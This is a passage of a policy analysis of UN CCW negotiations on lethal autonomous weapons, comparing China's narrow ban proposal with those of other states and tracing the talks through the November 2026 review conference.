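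Stop Killer Robots likewise wanted to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and weapons designed to target humans. Its argument, which Acheson quotes, relies more on dignity. The campaign wanted binding rules for all other autonomous weapons, arguing that governments would interpret national "best practices" very differently. China had asked the group to distinguish weapons used against people from those used against equipment, but China's own proposed ban does not make this distinction.

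The United States and its five partners proposed principles and good practices, not a new treaty, and each country would implement them "as appropriate" in its national system. They were wary of defining a general threshold of autonomy by technical criteria alone, because autonomy is a matter of degree, can vary between functions of the same weapon, and is understood differently as technology advances. China's list relies partly on technical criteria. The American delegation also thought it too early to choose a legal form. Switzerland told the six that voluntary measures could supplement binding rules but not replace them. The Americans answered that non-binding instruments had helped to develop the law before, and cited the Montreux Document, a text on private military companies.

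The six states' standard is broader than China's in one respect. They wrote that developers must make weapons whose effects people can anticipate and control, as far as distinction and proportionality require. A drone that operators can switch off but whose attacks nobody can anticipate would fail this standard and fall outside China's ban. The six listed more things that weapons must not do, but they wanted no new legal obligations, whereas China was considering a legal instrument for very few weapons.

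Russia wanted no new rules. According to Acheson, its delegation saw no basis for "restrictive regimes" in IHL or in the principles of humanity, and did not think the law needed modernising. Russia preferred to discuss how to apply existing law, for example through legal training for soldiers and legal advice to commanders. It also praised the weapons as "devoid of weakness inherent in human beings", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions*. Cuba answered that the CCW exists to prohibit and govern weapons, not to discuss their benefits. In November 2026, American and Russian opposition still left open whether future measures would be binding, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

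### The radar-hunting munition under each proposal

The munition that attacks specified radar signals and cannot be recalled falls into neither of China's categories. None of these governments or organisations has classified it, so the classifications below are inferences from their wording.

| Proposal | Would it ban the munition? | What would limit its use? |
|---|---|---|
| China | No: it has only three of the five characteristics | Unclear, since it also fails the suspension test |
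| Seven European states | Probably not: people launch it within a chain of command | Limits on area and time; deactivation if technically feasible |
| Argentina and 22 other states | Only if it is too unpredictable or uncontrollable to meet legal requirements | Limits on target, duration, area and scale; timely deactivation |
| ICRC | Only if its effects are too unpredictable; its targets are not people | Legal restrictions that allow human judgement over each attack |
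| Stop Killer Robots | Only if people cannot meaningfully control it | Binding limits similar to those of the 23 states |
| United States and five partners | No, if it has some lawful use | Existing law; good practices such as self-destruct mechanisms |
| Russia | No | Existing law |

None of the proposals clearly bans the munition. Its users can predict fairly well what it will hit over open sea, where the only radars belong to enemy warships, but they may not be able to near a civilian airport. The European exception for deactivation might not help its owners much, because the manufacturer of the similar Harpy has developed a datalink, which suggests that recall is technically feasible.

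The proposals differ more if the munition changes. Suppose it targeted people by their body heat in an area where its users expected only enemy soldiers. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would ban it outright, but China would not, because the munition would still have a specified type of target and would not learn. Now suppose it targeted radars but could learn on its own in flight to attack new kinds of signal, in ways nobody had foreseen. The 23 states and the ICRC would have good grounds to ban it as unpredictable, and it would probably fail the American-led standard too. Unless it attacked regardless of target, it would have only four of the five characteristics, so China's proposal would not ban it.

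### Convergence or difference

Observers who looked at the structure of the proposals in 2022 tended to see agreement. Boulanin judged that the gap between states had narrowed and grouped China's paper with that of the seven European states. Even the American-led group acknowledged that its approach and a two-tier one were not necessarily mutually exclusive. Stop Killer Robots went further and wrote that every proposal except Russia's combined prohibitions with regulations. This overstated what the American-led group proposed, since its prohibitions mostly restated existing law and its other measures were voluntary.

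UNIDIR counted China among the states calling for new law, and saw similarities between China's suspension test and the controls that Chile, Mexico and the European states wanted. But it likened China's position on regulation to that of the American-led group, since both left implementation to each country. Acheson put more emphasis on China's differences from other states, observing that most supported two tracks but that China had its own approach to deciding which weapons belonged in each.

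The agreement on structure had little effect on the group's work that year. Acheson (2022), in *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum*, reports that on 28 July most participants wanted the next mandate to reflect the convergence on two tiers, but Russia, India and a few others resisted. Acheson does not name China on either side of that dispute.

Few governments' reactions to China's paper are on record. In Acheson's account of the opening day, Canada is the only named state that responded directly to China's paper, with questions about lethality. Cuba and Venezuela raised similar concerns, but about Russia's paper.

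## China's conduct since 2022 and the dispute over its motives

Observers have offered three explanations for why China proposed a ban that would prohibit almost nothing. It may want to protect its own weapons programmes, its diplomats and generals may want different things, or it may believe that most military autonomy is legitimate. China's statements and votes since 2022 fit some of these explanations better than others.

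### Ambiguity as a strategy

Kania gave the least charitable explanation of China's motives in April 2018, four days after China announced that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Kania suggested that China might be keeping its legal position ambiguous so that it could develop such weapons while appearing to support a ban. It might also hope to pressure the United States and other democracies, where the public is more sensitive to the issue. Kania linked this to "legal warfare", the Chinese military's approach of using law to discredit and restrict an adversary without accepting restrictions itself.

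Kania offered this as a possibility and gave evidence on both sides. On cyber issues, China repeatedly denounced American "hegemonism" while developing its own offensive capabilities. Its reported rejection of a UN expert group's final report in 2017 contributed to the collapse of that process. But Kania also cited Iain Johnston's finding that China after Mao had sometimes accepted arms control treaties that constrained it.

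In a 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Gerald Mako puts more weight on the conditions China attaches to a treaty. In 2024 China said it would back a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe", which Mako takes to mean after states agree on definitions and scope. Under the consensus rule, any state can keep those questions open. China can therefore promise to support a treaty without having to sign one, as long as Russia or the United States objects. Mako sees no realistic prospect that outside pressure will make China accept stricter rules.

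A less cynical reason to wait is that a treaty without the United States and Russia would restrict China's forces but not theirs. A government worried about its rivals would reasonably want them bound by the same rules, and Mako notes that China prefers the CCW as a forum because the major powers belong to it.

### Competing interests inside China

Qiao-Franco and Bode explain China's position without assuming that it follows a single plan. They draw on practice theory, which holds that norms grow partly out of what people routinely do in their work, not only out of what governments declare. They studied Chinese practices in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy, and concluded that these produce different ideas of how much control humans should keep over machines, which pull China's position in different directions.

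An invented example shows how this could lead to a list like China's. A technology company wants no limits on software that it also sells to civilians, an officer wants machines that obey orders, and a diplomat wants China to look responsible. A ban that covers only weapons nobody can control would satisfy all three, even if none of them meant to deceive anyone.

The air force's drone-swarm announcement, made on the day the diplomats backed a ban, could be evidence of duplicity, or that the air force and the foreign ministry paid little attention to each other. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what the two had said to each other beforehand. Qiao-Franco and Bode's explanation is also hard to refute, because almost any inconsistent behaviour can be attributed to competing practices.

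### China's own account

China says it is balancing military and humanitarian concerns. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), delivered to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that October, China's delegation urged states to balance "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns". It also urged them to show restraint in developing weapons that use AI and to prevent indiscriminate killing.

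This explains well why China would not ban a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, but not why a weapon must have all five characteristics before states prohibit it. A machine that kills regardless of its target has no legitimate defensive use even if it never learns, and a balance between defence and humanity seems to require banning it too. China may think existing law already deals with such a machine, but then existing law also deals with the weapons China proposes to ban.

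### Chinese weapons

The suspicious view of China's motives is more convincing if China wants weapons that fall just outside its proposed ban. The best-documented example is the Harpy, a radar-hunting weapon that China imported from Israel, although it is unclear whether any force has fielded such weapons in an autonomous mode.

The other evidence mostly concerns development. In 2018 Kania described Chinese military work on swarms, on AI support for commanders' decisions, and on "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which software adapts to the enemy's signals. A research programme or competition is evidence that an armed force is interested, but not that its units have a working weapon. In 2026 Mako wrote that China was developing many of the autonomous capabilities its ban would not cover, but did not name any of them. Outsiders also cannot see how China would classify its own systems, because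 it discloses little about its weapons reviews.

None of this work requires a weapon that nobody can stop. Chinese commanders also have a political reason to avoid one, because the army is the armed wing of the Communist Party and must keep the party in power. Kania recalls that a Chinese chatbot went offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the party. A military that worries about losing control of its software could sincerely support banning uncontrollable weapons and still want no limits on weapons it can supervise.

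### Statements and votes in 2025

In the October 2025 statement, China supported negotiating a legally binding instrument on LAWS "when the conditions are mature". It wanted states to agree first on "working characterisations", meaning provisional definitions, and on the scope of regulation. In 2016 and 2022, China had also asked for states to agree on a definition first.

About a week later, on 6 November, the committee voted on a draft resolution that urged states to complete the elements of an instrument. Mako reports that 156 states supported it, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so a vote in favour would have committed China to little. The resolution built on the CCW group's own work, so a desire to keep the subject in the CCW is a weak explanation for China's abstention. By abstaining, China avoided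 both endorsing the call for urgency and joining the two powers that openly opposed it.

China then submitted a working paper to the yearly meeting of CCW states (China, 2025). Much of it concerns landmines and the general state of the convention. China called the CCW the most appropriate forum for LAWS and wanted "substantive progress as soon as possible", but did not mention a binding instrument or the five characteristics. It cited the 2021 position paper and another on ethics as examples of its contributions on military AI, but not the 2022 working paper.

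The list of contributions was only a set of examples, and according to Mako, China kept its cumulative threshold in the expert group's sessions through 2025, so this should not be read as a withdrawal. Still, China had stopped promoting its most specific idea in a paper where it could easily have repeated it.

### The expert group's last year

The group spent 2026 finishing the "rolling text", a set of draft elements for an instrument. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had been revising the text since 2024. Support for turning it into a treaty had grown quickly. A count by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project linked to Stop Killer Robots, found by September that 76 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the text (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

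China was not prominent in this work. It helped pay for a programme that brought nine delegates to the March session, but it submitted no working paper during the year. The list kept by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, has papers from Egypt, Türkiye, the Red Cross, a private association and the chair. Automated Decision Research counted 26 countries that spoke at least five times in March. It named 25 of them, not including China.

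This counts a little against the idea that China uses the talks to pressure Washington, since a government with that aim would probably speak more often. It fits better with Mako's view that China is comfortable with its position and sees no need to change it. Mako had predicted in March that China would repeat familiar themes and the group would make only small changes to its text.

### A definition without most of the list

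CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, describes a LAWS by what it does, as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The table compares China's list with that version and with the compromise on lethality that delegates discussed at the final session.

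| China's characteristic | The group's draft description of LAWS |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Kept in the name, but a particular use need not kill anyone |
| Autonomy | Kept in a weaker form: no operator intervenes while the system identifies, selects and engages a target |
| Impossibility of termination | Not required |
| Indiscriminate killing | Not required |
| Evolution | Not required |

China's test for autonomy is whether humans are absent from the entire task. The group's test covers only the steps that lead to an attack, and a system can still be a LAWS if a human operator set the parameters for its targets. The radar-hunting munition, which fell outside China's 2018 definition because it was neither indiscriminate nor able to learn, would therefore probably be a LAWS under the group's test.

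The exact limits remained in dispute until the final session, which opened on 31 August 2026. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) had urged states not to weaken the description or reduce its scope. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of one meeting, records delegates arguing over a sentence that would exclude some weapons whose operator had already chosen a specific target or group of targets. Germany mentioned "fire-and-forget" systems as an example of what it would exclude. Ireland called the sentence a loophole, because an operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer and further a weapon flies.

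Bangladesh explained that a "specific group of targets" could let a machine pick individual targets within a category, while a "group of specific targets" means that a human has determined each one. Because users of the radar-hunting munition choose a type of signal and not particular radars, only the first wording would let them argue that enemy air-defence radars are a specific group and that their munition is not a LAWS.

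South Korea wanted to add lethal force to the main definition. Panama, Ireland and Colombia defended the existing compromise, and Panama objected that the word "lethal" has no basis in international humanitarian law. China had a stake in the question because it had insisted on lethality in 2022, and other governments were now making a similar case.

### Whether China gave way

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, asks in its subtitle whether this was "Consensus Without Agreement". The week after the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also judged that the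 report understated the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

By not blocking the report, China accepted that the talks could proceed without its 2018 definition. This was a modest concession, because China had already given up that definition of LAWS in its 2022 paper. A broad definition of LAWS is also compatible with a very narrow ban on some of them. The group asked states to endorse its elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so China could still defend its own position later.

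The treatment of unpredictable weapons is closer to a real concession. According to the chair, the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. A drone that learned in unexpected ways but could be switched off by its operators would have trouble meeting this requirement, although China's proposal would not ban it. But the report is not binding, and states disagreed about what they had accepted. In closing statements transcribed by the United Nations, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

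China responded at a preparatory meeting the next week, according to another machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. China welcomed the report, supported "continuous development of rules" within the CCW, and hoped that states would agree on "a mutually acceptable mandate" for the next step. It did not mention the five characteristics or ask for a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

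Other governments took clearer positions at the same meeting. Austria said that another round of discussion would settle nothing and asked for a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", wording very close to China's. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. China's two-tier proposal puts it closer to Austria on the form of the rules, but it is closer to Russia on national discretion.

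The report was also a test of China's promise of October 2025. China had wanted agreement on a working definition and on the scope of regulation before any negotiation, and the group had now produced a definition by consensus. If China had been waiting only for a definition, it should have become more willing to negotiate. China could answer that states still disagreed about which weapons to regulate and how, and that a mandate unacceptable to Russia or the United States would fail anyway. Britain used similarly cautious language, calling for a way forward that could "command broad support".

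### The November 2026 mandate

CCW states began their five-yearly review conference in Geneva on 16 November. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), published that day, quoted the head of Stop Killer Robots as saying that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument. The article names the United States, Israel and Russia among them, but not China.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority's proposal was weakened over the week. At first, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. On Friday night, supporters of a treaty offered a series of concessions, including an instrument with both "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday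 morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and neither was in the text by half past three.

In their final decision of 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but they did not settle its content or legal status. Løvold considers the outcome a victory for the United States and Russia, since either can veto a later move to binding rules.

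Some of the discarded wording would have suited China. An instrument with binding and non-binding elements could have combined a legal ban on unacceptable weapons with national measures for acceptable ones, as China proposed in 2022. Deleting "prohibitions and restrictions" removed the draft's only explicit reference to two tiers. Løvold does not mention China in this account, either as an opponent or as a defender of the stronger text.

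China's absence from the list of objectors is weak evidence that it would accept binding rules. If China privately disliked a treaty, it would not need to object while Russia was already doing so. It might also stay silent if it wanted a treaty but saw no point in arguing against a veto. Better evidence would come from a vote or a draft on which Russia and the United States had dropped their objections and only China's consent was missing.
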